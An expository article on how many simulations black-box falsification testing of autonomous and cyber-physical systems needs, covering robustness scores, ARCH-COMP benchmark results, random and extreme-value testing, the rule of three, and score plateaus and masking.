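# Sample efficiency in black-box testing of autonomous systems

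## Finding failures when every test is a simulation

Black-box testing of autonomous systems searches for conditions that make a self-driving car, an aircraft controller or a similar machine fail, using only the machine's inputs and outputs. Engineers do much of this testing in simulators because real-world trials are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. But simulations can be slow too. One run takes seconds on a small model and more than an hour on a detailed one, and a test campaign may need hundreds or thousands of runs. Much of the research therefore concerns sample efficiency, meaning how few simulations a method needs to reach a stated result, such as a first failure.

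The system under test is the controller, vehicle or driving software in which engineers are looking for failures. The simulator computes its environment, including the road, other traffic, pedestrians and the driver's pedal input. A scenario fixes most of this environment but leaves a few numbers open. For example, *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) describes an emergency-braking scenario with three open numbers: the car's target speed, the distance at which a pedestrian starts to cross, and the pedestrian's walking speed. Each choice of the three numbers is one test. The simulator records what happens over time, and a specification, which states precisely what the system must do, determines from this record whether the system passes or fails.

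In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021) describe a tester who chooses a disturbance x, a simulator that computes a trajectory s = f(x), and a specification ψ that the trajectory either satisfies or violates. They call a system a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. The second condition covers much of modern practice, because a tester may have every weight of a large neural network and still have no better option than to run it and observe its behavior.

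Formal verification, the alternative to black-box testing, can prove that no failure exists, but it often fails on industrial models. In *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models*, Menghi, Nejati and colleagues (2019) point out that models in Simulink, a widely used language for control systems, can import arbitrary C code, that engineers have to translate such constructs into logic case by case, and that the general verification problem is undecidable. Black-box testing avoids these difficulties but can't prove that a system has no failures, so a test campaign that finds none only makes it more likely that failures are rare.

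### The AT1 requirement

In AT1, a small example benchmark, the system under test is a Simulink model of a car with an automatic transmission. The car starts at rest. Its inputs are the throttle, from 0 to 100, and the brake, from 0 to 325. Its outputs are the speed, the engine speed and the selected gear. AT1 requires the speed to stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds.

Throttle and brake are signals, with a value at every instant, and no search can handle infinitely many values. Testers therefore pick values at a few chosen times, called control points, and let the program interpolate between them. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use seven control points for the throttle and three for the brake, evenly spaced over a 50-second run. A test is then a list of ten numbers. They give two such lists, both with the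 brake at zero throughout:

| Throttle at the seven control points | Peak speed in the first 20 s | Robustness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 119.6 | +0.42 | pass |
| 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 120.2 | −0.21 | fail |

In the upper row, the third control point falls at about 16.7 seconds and the fourth at 25, so the throttle is already closing when the 20-second window ends. The car passes 120 shortly after the window, when AT1 no longer applies. The lower row is a counterexample, an input that makes the system violate its specification. Searching for a counterexample is called falsification.

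The robustness column makes a directed search possible. Robustness here is a number that measures by how much a run satisfies its specification, with negative values meaning a violation. A simple "pass" would not distinguish the near miss from a run in which the car stayed parked. From the near miss's value of +0.42, the tester can infer that a slightly different input might cause a violation.

To compute such numbers automatically, researchers usually write specifications in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on signals over time. AT1 reads: always, from 0 to 20 seconds, speed ≤ 120. At each instant the condition has a margin, 120 minus the speed. "Always" takes the minimum of the margin over the window, because a promise about every instant is only as good as its worst instant. So

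robustness of AT1 = min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 20 of (120 − speed(t)) = 120 − peak speed in the window.

"Eventually" takes the maximum instead, since one good instant is enough. Corso and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that must come within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the next 100 seconds. Its robustness is the maximum of 10 minus the distance over that time. The two operators can also be nested. One benchmark with five cars following one another requires that, at every moment of the first 70 seconds, the last two cars be at least 15 apart at some point in the next 30 seconds. To compute the robustness, the program finds the highest value in each 30-second stretch and reports the lowest of these values.

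Falsification thus becomes a problem of minimising robustness. Menghi and colleagues set out the basic loop. The program draws control points at random within their ranges, interpolates them into signals, runs the simulator and computes the robustness. If the result is negative, it stops and returns the input. Otherwise it generates a new input or alters an earlier one, and repeats the process until it has used up the simulation budget, which is the number of simulations (or hours of simulator time) allowed. For AT1 the search space has ten dimensions. Methods differ almost entirely in how they pick the next point to try. Robustness is an imperfect guide to that choice, notably where a signal such as the gear takes only a few values.

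The tester chooses the number of control points. More points allow more varied signals but give the search a larger space to cover. The satellite model that Menghi and colleagues test has four temperature inputs with 16 control points each, so each test requires 64 numbers.

### One failure, many failures, or a failure rate

Whether a simulation budget is large enough depends on the goal of testing. Falsification stops at the first counterexample, which suits an engineer who wants to know whether a controller is broken and will repair it before testing again. Searching for the most likely failure is similar, but it requires a model p(x) of how often each disturbance occurs in reality, and it continues after the first failure to look for a more probable one.

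Understanding how a system fails requires finding many different failures, and such a search normally runs until its budget is gone. Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues (2023), in *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing*, revisit a study that counted two failures as distinct if they differed in at least one input value. By that rule, moving a pedestrian slightly to the left yields a new failure even though the car hits the pedestrian in essentially the same way, so a method can score well by finding the same crash repeatedly. Sorokin and colleagues instead group failures into clusters by features such as speed and minimum distance. In their emergency-braking scenario, a search that replaced some simulations with a fast predictive model found 164 failures per run on average, against 76 for a search that simulated everything in detail, but it reached 11% of the clusters, compared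 with 60% for the slower search.

Estimating how often failures occur is the goal that takes the most tests. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, call it an important step in certifying safety-critical systems. The failure probability p is the expected share of runs that fail when disturbances follow p(x). If the tester simply samples disturbances from p(x), the first failure takes about 1/p tests on average. The relative error of the estimate after N tests is roughly 1/√(Np), so estimating p to within 10% takes about 100/p tests. If p is one in a thousand and each test takes 30 seconds, finding the first failure takes about 8 hours and estimating p takes about 35 days. More efficient sampling reduces both times, but estimating p remains harder.

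Part-X is an algorithm that repeatedly divides the input space and puts 95% confidence bounds on the share of it that violates a requirement. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) report in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* that Part-X found a counterexample to AT1 in all ten of its runs, after 35 simulations on average. Even with up to 2,000 simulations per run, its bounds on the violating share still ran from zero to 0.07%. This share weights every input equally, so converting it to a probability of failure on the road requires a model of how people drive.

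### What a simulation costs

Published running times per test differ by a factor of more than 250. Sorokin and colleagues report about 30 seconds for emergency braking in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and about 320 seconds for a motorway lane change in BeamNG.tech, which models vehicles with soft-body physics. Both figures include a little overhead from the search because they are the whole search time divided by the number of tests. Nejati and colleagues give 19 seconds for automated valet parking and 1.2 minutes for emergency braking, both for ten seconds of simulated traffic in the simulator PreScan. The satellite model of Menghi and colleagues takes the longest, at about 84 minutes to simulate 24 hours of flight. The last column below multiplies each figure by 1,500 tests, a common budget in research.

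| Test | Time per test | 1,500 tests, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| Valet parking, PreScan | 19 s | 7.9 hours |
| Emergency braking, CARLA | about 30 s | 12.5 hours |
| Emergency braking, PreScan | 1.2 min | 30 hours |
| Motorway lane change, BeamNG.tech | about 320 s | 5.6 days |
| Satellite, 24 simulated hours | about 84 min | 87.5 days |

Deciding what to test takes almost none of the time in simulation-based testing. *VAST* (Ito and Azumi, 2026) measured a chain of tools around Autoware, an open-source driving stack, and found that drawing a new scenario took under 0.1 seconds, while running the simulation and restarting the software took most of the rest. In 25 unconstrained runs at a blind junction, averaging about 104 seconds each, there were ten close calls, or one every 260 seconds. The next 25 runs confined the other vehicle to a band near the junction and released it as the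 car under test approached. They produced 20 close calls, or one every 110 seconds. Each run was only slightly faster, at about 88 seconds, so most of the gain came from choosing scenarios more likely to produce a close call, which is the aim of every search method in this field.

Research on these methods takes even more simulation time, because most searches involve chance and a fair comparison repeats each one many times. Menghi and colleagues estimated that their planned experiments would take around 50 years on the satellite model. They used five small public models instead and conjectured that the rankings would carry over, reasoning that the models were built in similarly complex ways, but they could not check this. Much of the evidence on sample efficiency likewise comes from models that run fast, and engineers then apply it to slower models.

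Running tests in parallel saves time, within limits. The experiments on the small models alone needed about 99 days of computing, which a cluster cut to about 15. Repeated runs and randomly drawn tests are easy to spread across machines because they do not depend on one another. A search that learns from its results has to wait for them before choosing more tests. In the CARLA braking scenario, the search that used only the detailed simulator ran 360 tests in three hours, in 18 batches of 20. Twenty machines could in principle cut that to nine minutes, but adding more would not shorten it further. A method that uses each result to choose the next test gains nothing from extra machines within a single run, so 40 such tests on the satellite still take 56 hours. Spreading tests across machines also does not reduce the total amount of computing or its cost.

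### Counting the whole cost

The number of simulations is the usual measure of a search method, but it is only one factor in what a campaign costs:

total cost = set-up cost + number of tests × (simulation cost + searcher's own cost per test).

The searcher is the program that picks the next test, and searcher time is how long it takes to pick. Any of the terms can be the largest part of the total. *FaultGene* is a tool that writes fault-injection tests for driving software running on its real embedded computer. For 1,000 runs covering 20 fault types, *FaultGene* (2026) estimates that the older workflow needs 12 hours of preparation per type, or 240 hours in all, and that the runs take another 200 hours. Cutting preparation to 10 minutes per type would reduce the total from 440 hours to 203 for the same 1,000 runs.

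A comparison can also mislead by leaving out set-up time. The method of Sorokin and colleagues sends some tests to a fast, simplified simulator and the others to a slow, detailed one, and it first needs 7.4 hours of paired runs to learn which tests can safely go to the fast one. In the braking scenario, the method took 44 seconds of search per failure excluding those hours, and 62 seconds when they were shared among six campaigns. If they had all been counted against a single campaign, the figure would have been about 152 seconds, slightly worse than the 142 seconds of using the detailed simulator throughout. On these numbers, the method saves time for a team that tests the same system repeatedly, but not for one that tests it once.

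For decades, searchers took negligible time to choose each test, but that is no longer always true. When Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues had language models pick the tests for the automatic-transmission car, one round of the loop took between 4.4 and 81.8 seconds on average, depending on the model and on how long it reasoned. As a rough estimate, adding the slowest of these times to a 30-second CARLA run makes each test take nearly four times as long. To break even, the language model would have to need only about a quarter as many tests as a searcher that chooses them instantly. Adding the same time to an 84-minute satellite run lengthens it by less than 2%, so almost any reduction in the number of simulations would make up for it. There are also fees, since the language models ran on paid services.

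Running time depends on hardware, so other researchers can't reproduce a result reported only that way. Nejati and colleagues note that the number of simulations is easier to compare between laboratories, though it doesn't account for the fact that a round may take longer with one method than with another. A careful comparison therefore reports both running time and the number of simulations.

### The ARCH-COMP competition

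Many of the published comparisons use the rules of the falsification category of ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for tools that test or verify hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with abrupt switches such as gear changes. Khandait and colleagues describe the 2026 edition, in which eight tools took part. Each team runs its tool ten times on every requirement, with a cap of 1,500 simulations per run. The organisers report the falsification rate, which is the share of runs that found a counterexample, and the mean and median number of simulations in those successful runs. Because the mean and median leave out failed runs, readers need the falsification rate to interpret them. On one gear requirement, for example, Part-X had a mean of 863 simulations, but only three of its ten runs succeeded. Teams use their own computers, and reporting running times is optional.

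Two rules govern the shape of the inputs. Under the free rule, which the organisers call Instance 1, each team chooses its own control points and interpolation, provided that the choice is reasonable and doesn't rely on knowledge of the answer. The ten-number description of AT1 is one such choice. Under the fixed rule, Instance 2, the organisers prescribe the form, usually signals that stay constant between jumps at set times; for the car, throttle and brake may jump at most once every five seconds. The rule can decide the outcome, so a result means little unless the reader knows which one applied. For example, one requirement is that the car stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Part-X found no violations with the smooth signals it used under the free rule, but found one in all ten runs under the fixed rule, after 13 simulations on average. For the same requirement on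 second gear, it needed only 6 simulations with the smooth signals, compared with 67 under the fixed rule.

The benchmark models are small, and most of them are not autonomous vehicles in the everyday sense:

| Model | System | What the search varies | What must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | car with automatic transmission | throttle, brake | limits on speed, engine speed and gear changes |
| AFC | fuel controller of a car engine | throttle, engine speed | air–fuel ratio stays close to its target |
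| NN | neural network positioning a levitating magnet | target position | magnet settles near the target |
| CC | five cars, four following the first | throttle and brake of the first car | limits on the gaps between cars |
| F16 | ground-collision avoidance of a fighter aircraft | initial roll, pitch and yaw | altitude stays above zero for 15 s |
| SC | steam condenser run by a neural network | one input signal | pressure stays within a narrow band |
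| PM | pacemaker | lower limit on the heart rate | 8 to 15 paces in ten seconds |
| SB | five synthetic models | one or two signals | formulas built to be hard to violate |

Since 2021 the organisers have also checked the submitted counterexamples by running them through a reference program, where that program supports the model. Ordinary mistakes are enough to justify this check, and the organisers stress that they suspect nobody of cheating. Nejati and colleagues reviewed three years of results for ARIsTEO, a tool that some of them had built. In 2020 it had violated the requirement CC4, on the gap between the last two cars, on the first simulation in all 50 runs. The requirement listed the two cars in the wrong order, which made it false from the start, and the simulation was also too short. With both errors corrected, the tool never violated CC4 in 2021 or 2022. The rules have also changed.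 In 2020 and 2021 each team made 50 runs of at most 300 simulations, and in 2022 each made ten runs with no cap on the number of simulations. Falsification rates from different years are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same tool on the same requirement.

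## Setting the budget with random and extreme-value tests

Before choosing a search method, an engineer can estimate how many simulations a campaign will need. The estimate starts from the simplest method, which draws each test independently at random. The number of simulations it needs depends only on p, the share of random tests that fail, and a short trial gives a rough value for p. The estimate then serves as a baseline for judging more elaborate search methods.

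### The average wait and the 95% budget

Suppose that each test fails with probability p, independently of the others, and let W be the average number of tests up to and including the first failure. The first test always counts as one. With probability 1 − p it passes, and the tester is back at the start with an average of W tests still to run. So

W = 1 + (1 − p)W, which gives W = 1/p.

The average makes a poor budget, because more than a third of campaigns run longer than that. The chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for n = 1/p comes to about 37% when p is small. For a 95% chance of at least one failure, (1 − p)ⁿ must be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

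n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. By the same formula, a 99% chance takes about 4.6/p tests, and half of all campaigns finish within 0.69/p.

The formula can also be used to calculate how rare a failure a given budget is likely to find. At about 320 seconds per test, three days allow 810 tests of the motorway lane change. These will find, with 95% probability, any kind of failure that affects at least 3/810 of random tests, or 0.37%. Finding rarer failures with the same probability requires more time or a better way of choosing tests.

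### Random testing in the competition

Khandait and colleagues also report results for uniform random testing, in which every value within an input's range is equally likely. Under the free rule, random testing found a violation in all ten runs for 12 of the 18 requirements tried, and ten of those 12 took fewer than 80 simulations on average. The table gives a selection, from easy to hard. The last two columns are calculated from the published results.

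| Requirement | What must hold | Runs with a violation | Mean simulations in those runs | Estimated p | Tests for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT2 | engine speed below 4,750 for 10 s | 10 of 10 | 7.6 | 0.13 | 22 |
| AT6b | if engine speed stays below 3,000 for 30 s, speed stays below 50 for the first 8 s | 10 of 10 | 251.3 | 0.004 | about 750 |
| CCx | neighbouring cars more than 7.5 apart for 50 s | 7 of 10 | 338.1 | 0.001 | about 2,900 |
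| AT54 | car stays in fourth gear for 2.5 s after shifting into it | 3 of 10 | 932.0 | 0.0002 | about 13,300 |
| AT1 | speed at or below 120 for 20 s | 0 of 10 | – | below 0.0002 | more than 15,000 |

Where all ten runs succeeded, p is one divided by the mean. Where some runs found no failure, this formula overestimates p because the published mean leaves those runs out. For AT54, it would suggest one failure every 932 tests. Including the 10,500 simulations from the seven unsuccessful runs gives three failures in about 13,300 tests, or one in 4,400, which makes the requirement almost five times harder to falsify than the formula suggests.

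The formula predicts medians close to the reported ones. For AT2, it predicts that half of all runs will finish within 5 simulations, and the reported median is 5. For AT6b, it predicts 174 simulations, and the reported median is 189.

Ten failures give only a rough estimate of p. For AT6b, a 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 0.0019 to 0.0068, so the 95% budget could be between about 440 and 1,570 tests. A cautious engineer would use the low end of p and budget for about 1,570 tests.

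### When every random test passes

AT1 passed all 15,000 random tests. This doesn't show that p is zero, but it does limit how large p can be. If p were 0.0002, the chance of 15,000 passes in a row would be 0.9998 to the power 15,000, which is 5%. With any larger p, such a run of luck would be even less likely, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below 0.0002. In general, after n passes and no failures,

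p < 3/n with 95% confidence.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and they use it well outside engineering. *Very Fast Streaming Submodular Function Maximization* (2020) applies it to an algorithm that picks out novel items from a stream of data. After 1,000 items with none worth keeping, the chance that a future item will be worth keeping is below 0.003. Reliability engineers use the same reasoning to plan experiments, as *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) explains. They choose the number of tests so that, if nothing fails, the result certifies a stated reliability at a stated confidence. Showing 99% reliability at 95% confidence takes 299 tests without a failure, and showing 99.9% takes 2,995.

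General-purpose formulas can require far more tests. Corso and colleagues give a bound for failure-free testing based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray from its true value. With 15,000 passes, it shows only that p is below about 0.011, a bound 55 times weaker than the rule of three gives. Lowering the bound to 0.001 would take about 1.8 million tests instead of 3,000. The difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality allows for any number of failures, while the rule of three uses the exact probability of seeing none. Corso and colleagues also describe a Bayesian alternative, in which the tester starts with a belief about p and updates it after every test. If all values of p are equally plausible at the start, the result is almost identical to the rule of three.

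The first of the rule's two assumptions is that the tests are independent. A simulator that carries state over from one run to the next, such as a warm cache or an unreset controller, can violate this assumption. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) handles this case by working out the least confidence an assessor should have after a given number of executions.

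The other assumption is that every test comes from the same distribution, so the bound applies only to that distribution. In the random tests of AT1, the throttle and the brake were each about half pressed on average, which is not how people drive. A driver on an empty road can easily hold the throttle down for 20 seconds, which breaks the requirement. So the failure rate among real drivers could be well above 0.0002.

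The shape of the signals also affects p. Random tests violated AT54 about once in 4,400 simulations under the free rule and once in 48 under the fixed rule, where signals jump between constant levels. The car and the requirement were the same, but p differed by a factor of about 90. For AT6b, violations were rarer under the fixed rule, and the average wait for one rose from 251 simulations to 472.

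An adaptive search that finds no failures gives no such bound, because its tests are not independent draws from one distribution. It chooses each test using earlier results and may run most of its tests in one small, safe region. ConBO-LS, a tool based on Bayesian optimisation, draws 100 points from the search space before it begins to adapt. If those are independent uniform draws and none fails, the rule of three puts p below about 3%. The rule doesn't apply to the hundreds of adaptive tests that follow, so it can't use them to tighten this bound. Some adaptive methods do estimate p correctly, but they have to correct for how they choose tests. Importance sampling, for instance, draws dangerous tests more often and then gives each one less weight in the estimate.

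A bound also requires that somebody ran the tests. The comparison by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues lists random testing as finding no violations in ten runs for four requirements on the levitating magnet, the F16 and the steam condenser. Those results come from *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which states that nobody had assessed random testing on these four requirements under the free rule. The zeros are therefore not evidence of how hard the requirements are.

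### Why even coverage fails in many dimensions

Random points clump together and leave gaps, but testers can use space-filling designs to spread tests more evenly. The best-known method is Latin hypercube sampling. To choose n tests, the program divides each input's range into n equal slices and places exactly one test in each slice. With five tests of throttle and brake, it shuffles the five throttle slices and five brake slices separately, pairs them off, and draws a random value within each slice. Other designs, such as Sobol sequences, place each new point in a gap left by earlier ones, so the tester doesn't have to fix n in advance.

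Corso and colleagues describe two measures of how well a set of tests fills the space. Dispersion is the radius of the largest ball that contains no test. Star discrepancy is the largest difference, over all regions, between the share of tests in a region and the region's share of the volume. For example, if half of the tests fall in a quarter of the space, the discrepancy is at least 0.25.

Latin hypercube sampling spreads tests across each input's range separately, which helps when a single input causes the failure. Suppose the system fails whenever one particular input is in the top 5% of its range. A Latin hypercube of 20 tests is certain to include a failure, while 20 random tests have only a 64% chance. But the design doesn't guarantee coverage of combinations, so if the failure needs two inputs to be in their top 5% at once, the Latin hypercube has a 5% chance of finding it, compared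 with 4.9% for random testing.

To cover the combinations, a tester would have to put at least one test in each cell of a grid. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs:

| Search | Numbers per test | Cells if each range is cut in two | Cells if each range is cut in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 3 | 8 | 1,000 |
| AT1, as described earlier | 10 | 1,024 | 10 billion |
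| Five cars, fixed rule | 40 | 1.1 trillion | 10⁴⁰ |
| Satellite | 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 10⁶⁴ |

At 30 seconds per test, the finer grid takes about eight hours for emergency braking and would take 9,500 years for AT1's ten numbers. Corso and colleagues note that longer scenarios make the problem worse because each extra stretch of time needs its own control points. Doubling a scenario's length with the same spacing between control points squares the number of cells.

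High dimension does not by itself make failures hard to find, however, because the expected number of random tests needed to find one depends only on p. The five-car model has 40 numbers under the fixed rule, too many for any campaign to cover the search space. Random testing still found a violation of CC1, a limit on the gap between the last two cars, after 16 simulations on average, because a large part of the space fails. Space-filling designs can sensibly replace plain random tests in low-dimensional problems, but in high-dimensional ones they offer little extra chance of finding a rare failure.

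### Extreme-value tests

An extreme-value test sets inputs to the ends of their ranges. For the automatic-transmission car, the simplest such tests hold the throttle and the brake constant at their limits:

| Throttle | Brake | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | touches neither pedal |
| 0 | 325 | brakes fully |
| 100 | 325 | presses both pedals to the floor |
| 100 | 0 | accelerates fully |

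The last row is the AT1 counterexample described earlier. Four simulations are therefore enough to find a violation that 15,000 random tests missed. (Language models propose the same input at their first attempt.)

Uniform sampling rarely comes near such a point because several numbers have to be extreme at the same time. In the ten-number description of AT1, four throttle values and two brake values shape the signals during the first 20 seconds. If a violation required each of these six to be in the outermost tenth of its range, at the correct end, a random test would have a probability of 0.1⁶, or one in a million, of meeting that condition, and 15,000 tests would have only a 1.5% chance of finding a violation. Random signals also tend to resemble one another because high and low values average out. The mean of four random throttle values exceeds 90 in only about one draw in 940.

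Ramezani, Claessen and colleagues (2022) studied extreme values systematically in *Testing Cyber-Physical Systems Using a Line-Search Falsification Method*, following an odd result in earlier experiments. The optimiser SNOBFIT had received the same score for every passing test, so it had no information about which direction to search in. It drifted towards the ends of the input ranges and did as well as or better than Nelder–Mead, a standard optimiser that received informative scores.

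They define a corner as a test in which every number is at its lower or upper limit, so a search over n numbers has 2ⁿ corners. Their baseline method, Hybrid Corner-Random, alternates between a new corner and a random test, then runs only random tests once it has tried every corner. Alternating takes at most about twice as many tests as the faster of the two would have needed alone.

The team compared the methods on the competition's 2019 benchmarks and some others, with 20 runs per requirement and up to 1,000 simulations per run. Random tests violated more requirements than corner tests, but corner tests were much faster where they worked. The alternating method violated more than either alone and did better overall than Nelder–Mead. Under the fixed rule, its first simulation violated CC2, another requirement on the gap between the last two cars, while every optimiser in the study needed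 more than one. A more elaborate method from the same paper, which searches along random lines through the space, did best overall. Its advantage over the baseline came from a minority of hard requirements that neither corner tests nor random tests could violate.

AT1 under the fixed rule was one of these hard cases, where neither method found a violation within 1,000 simulations. The number of corners may be part of the reason. If two signals can change every five seconds over a 50-second run, a test has 20 numbers and there are about a million corners, so whether a program finds a violation depends heavily on the order in which it tries them. Starting with the constant signals avoids this problem, because their number depends on how many signals there are and not on how many control points each has. That makes four tests for the car and 16 for the four-input satellite model.

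Some tools build extreme values into the search. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (Waga, 2020) presents the approach behind FalCAuN, which learns a simplified model of the system and checks it for violations. For the automatic-transmission car in the 2026 competition, FalCAuN used only the throttle values 0, 50 and 100 and the brake values 0 and 325, and found a violation of AT1 after 448 simulations. Using so few values left far fewer combinations to try, though the adaptive search also contributed to the result.

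Extreme-value tests can miss failures that need intermediate inputs. For example, AT6b can only fail if the engine speed stays below 3,000 while the car goes faster than 50. Full throttle pushes the engine speed past that limit, so the violation requires moderate throttle, which no constant extreme provides. Failures at the corners also can't be used to estimate p, because the tester chose those inputs deliberately.

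### Running a pilot

A pilot combines these methods in a small trial before anyone sets up a searcher. A reasonable version has four steps:

1. Run one ordinary test about five times with identical inputs.
2. Run the constant extreme-value tests.
3. Run between 20 and 100 random tests, depending on what a simulation costs.
4. Repeat any failures, along with the passing tests that came closest to failing.

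At 30 seconds per test, a pilot with 100 random tests takes about an hour. On the satellite model, at 84 minutes per test, the 16 constant extremes take 22 hours and 20 random tests take another 28. If all 20 pass, the tester can conclude only that p is below 14%, but that rules out a system that fails all the time.

Only the random tests can be used to estimate p, or to put an upper bound on it if none of them fails. The average time per test can be calculated from all of the tests, and should include restarts and crashed simulations. The repeats show whether the same input always gives the same result. If it doesn't, a single pass or failure is weak evidence, and the budget has to cover several runs of every candidate failure. Results near the limit need particular care. The AT1 counterexample, for instance, exceeds the limit by only 0.2, so a small change in the simulator's settings might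 turn it into a pass.

The pilot also gives an early indication of whether the robustness score can guide a searcher. If the scores vary, the engineer can sort the tests by score and see which inputs come with low scores. For AT1, these should be inputs with a high throttle and a light brake, which already points to the counterexample. If most tests share the same few scores, they give a searcher little guidance. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues observed this with the gear requirements, where robustness stays at fixed levels such as 0.5.

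An engineer who needs just one counterexample can stop as soon as the pilot finds one. If the campaign needs more failures, the pilot shows how much a better searcher could save. Even a perfect searcher has to run one test per failure, so compared with random testing it can save at most

(1/p − 1) × cost per test

for each failure it finds. The next table applies this formula to the failure rates of AT2 and AT6b, combined with simulation times from slower systems.

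| Cost per test | Largest saving per failure, p as for AT2 | Largest saving per failure, p as for AT6b |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 3.3 minutes | 2.1 hours |
| 320 s | 35 minutes | 22 hours |
| 84 min | 9.2 hours | 14.6 days |

Real search tools save less than this, and they take time to install and tune. They can also do worse than random testing on easy problems. On AT2, random testing needed 7.6 simulations on average, the surrogate-based tool ARIsTEO needed 17.2, and ATheNA, which uses simulated annealing and a partly hand-written score, needed 179.2. When failures are this common and simulations take little compute, it makes sense to keep running random tests, preferably on many machines at once.

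A searcher is worth trying when the possible saving is large compared with the effort of setting it up, or when the pilot finds no failures and the remaining budget is too small for random testing. A pilot of 100 simulations can replace the searcher's own opening round, since ConBO-LS begins with 100 sampled points and Ramezani and colleagues started Nelder–Mead from the best of 100 random tests.

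## Choosing the score and searching without a model

A guided search uses the scores of earlier tests to choose each new one, so its success depends on how good the score is. A search that keeps moving towards lower scores will reach a failure if scores fall steadily as tests get closer to one, but it will waste simulations if scores stay flat or lead elsewhere. The usual score is robustness, which can fail to guide the search in several ways, and every remedy has a drawback.

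### Plateaus

AT54 requires the car to stay in fourth gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. The gear is always 1, 2, 3 or 4, so any margin based on it takes only a few values. Suppose the specification scores "in fourth gear" as the gear minus 3.5, which gives 0.5 in fourth and −0.5 in third. Working through the formula then gives these scores:

| What the car does | Robustness of AT54 |
|---|---|
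| never leaves first gear | 2.5 |
| gets no higher than second | 1.5 |
| gets no higher than third | 0.5 |
| shifts into fourth and stays there | 0.5 |
| shifts into fourth and leaves after 2.6 s | 0.5 |
| shifts into fourth and leaves after 2.4 s | −0.5 |

The score helps a search get the car into third gear. After that it stays at 0.5 until the requirement fails, so a run that misses failure by a tenth of a second gets the same score as one that never reaches fourth. Such a flat region is called a plateau. AT51, the same requirement for first gear, has one too. The car starts in first, so to violate AT51 it has to shift up, drop back into first and leave it again within 2.5 seconds.

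Under the free rule, random testing violated AT51 in one of ten runs, and the tools ARIsTEO and ConBO-LS never did. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also failed to violate AT51 or AT54 with a language model, in ten runs of up to 100 simulations each. Under the fixed rule, random tests violate AT51 after about 20 simulations, and every tool tested on it found a violation in all ten runs. A plateau therefore does little harm when failures are common, because the search can find a failure by chance.

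Engineers can get off a plateau by writing a score of their own. Formica, Fan and Menghi (2022), in *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions*, present ATheNA, which mixes the two kinds of score:

f = p × f_a + (1 − p) × f_m.

Here f_a is the robustness, f_m is the hand-written score, and p is a weight between 0 and 1. The paper's example of f_m for a speed limit is the average brake minus the average throttle. This score falls as the driver accelerates harder, even if the robustness doesn't change.

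Even with equal weights (p = 0.5), this f_m easily outweighs a robustness that moves by a few units, because f_m can range from −100 to 325. The mixed score can also be negative for a test that passes. The near miss for AT1 described earlier has an average throttle of about 42 and no braking, which gives f ≈ −21. The verdict therefore still has to come from the robustness alone.

In tests on 39 combinations of requirements and input rules, ATheNA found 7.9% or 11.9% more failures, depending on the version, than S-TaLiRo, an established tool guided by robustness alone. The gain over hand-written scores alone was about the same. Formica and colleagues warn that a hand-written score reflects its author's bias and may focus the search on areas without failures.

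The competition had examples of both outcomes. Khandait and colleagues report that the ATheNA team set the weight of robustness to zero for AT51 and AT54. The team's score for AT51 rewards a throttle of 35, then 0, then 50 at the first three control points, together with heavy braking, which nearly specifies the failing input. It succeeded in five of ten runs under the free rule. The score for AT54 rewards throttle values that form an upward arc and brake values that form a downward one. It never succeeded, while random testing did in three runs. The team wrote these scores by reverse-engineering each model, which takes time that should count as part of the set-up and isn't possible for a true black box.

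### Masking

Masking occurs when a specification combines signals of different sizes and one hides the other. *Causality-Aided Falsification* (2017) uses the requirement that a car's speed always stay below 120 and its engine speed below 4,780. The robustness of the combined requirement is the smaller of the two margins. If the car is doing 60 with the engine at 4,700, the margins are 60 and 80, so the robustness is 60. The engine is within 2% of its limit and the car is only halfway to its own, yet the score depends on the car's speed alone. According to the paper, a conventional search is likely to try only to break the speed limit.

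"If … then" can be worse. AT6b, which limits the car's speed only if the engine speed stays below 3,000, holds when its condition is false or its conclusion is true. Its robustness is therefore the larger of two numbers:

robustness of AT6b = max(peak engine speed − 3,000, 50 − peak speed in the first 8 s).

A run in which the engine peaks at 3,100 rpm and the car reaches a speed of 49 is very nearly a violation, but it scores 100. A run in which the car barely moves scores about 50, so a search for the lowest score will select that run instead.

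The simplest remedy is to divide each margin by the range of its signal. In the first example, the margins become 0.5 for the car and 0.017 for the engine, so the search now tries to reduce the engine's margin. But Corso and colleagues point out that the ranges may not be known in advance. They also describe a method that scores each signal separately and decides at every iteration which score to minimise.

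ForeSee, another of the competition's tools, avoids comparing the signals. It picks one part of the formula to score numerically and treats the other parts as true or false. If it picks the speed condition in AT6b, any run in which the engine exceeds 3,000 passes with an infinite score, and every other run scores 50 minus its peak speed. The parked car still scores about 50, but a run that peaks at 49 with the engine just under 3,000 now scores 1.

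The drawback is a new plateau, since all runs with the engine above 3,000 now get the same score. ForeSee also has no way to determine beforehand which part is best to score, so it has to run simulations to try them, and a longer formula has more parts to try.

### Noisy simulators

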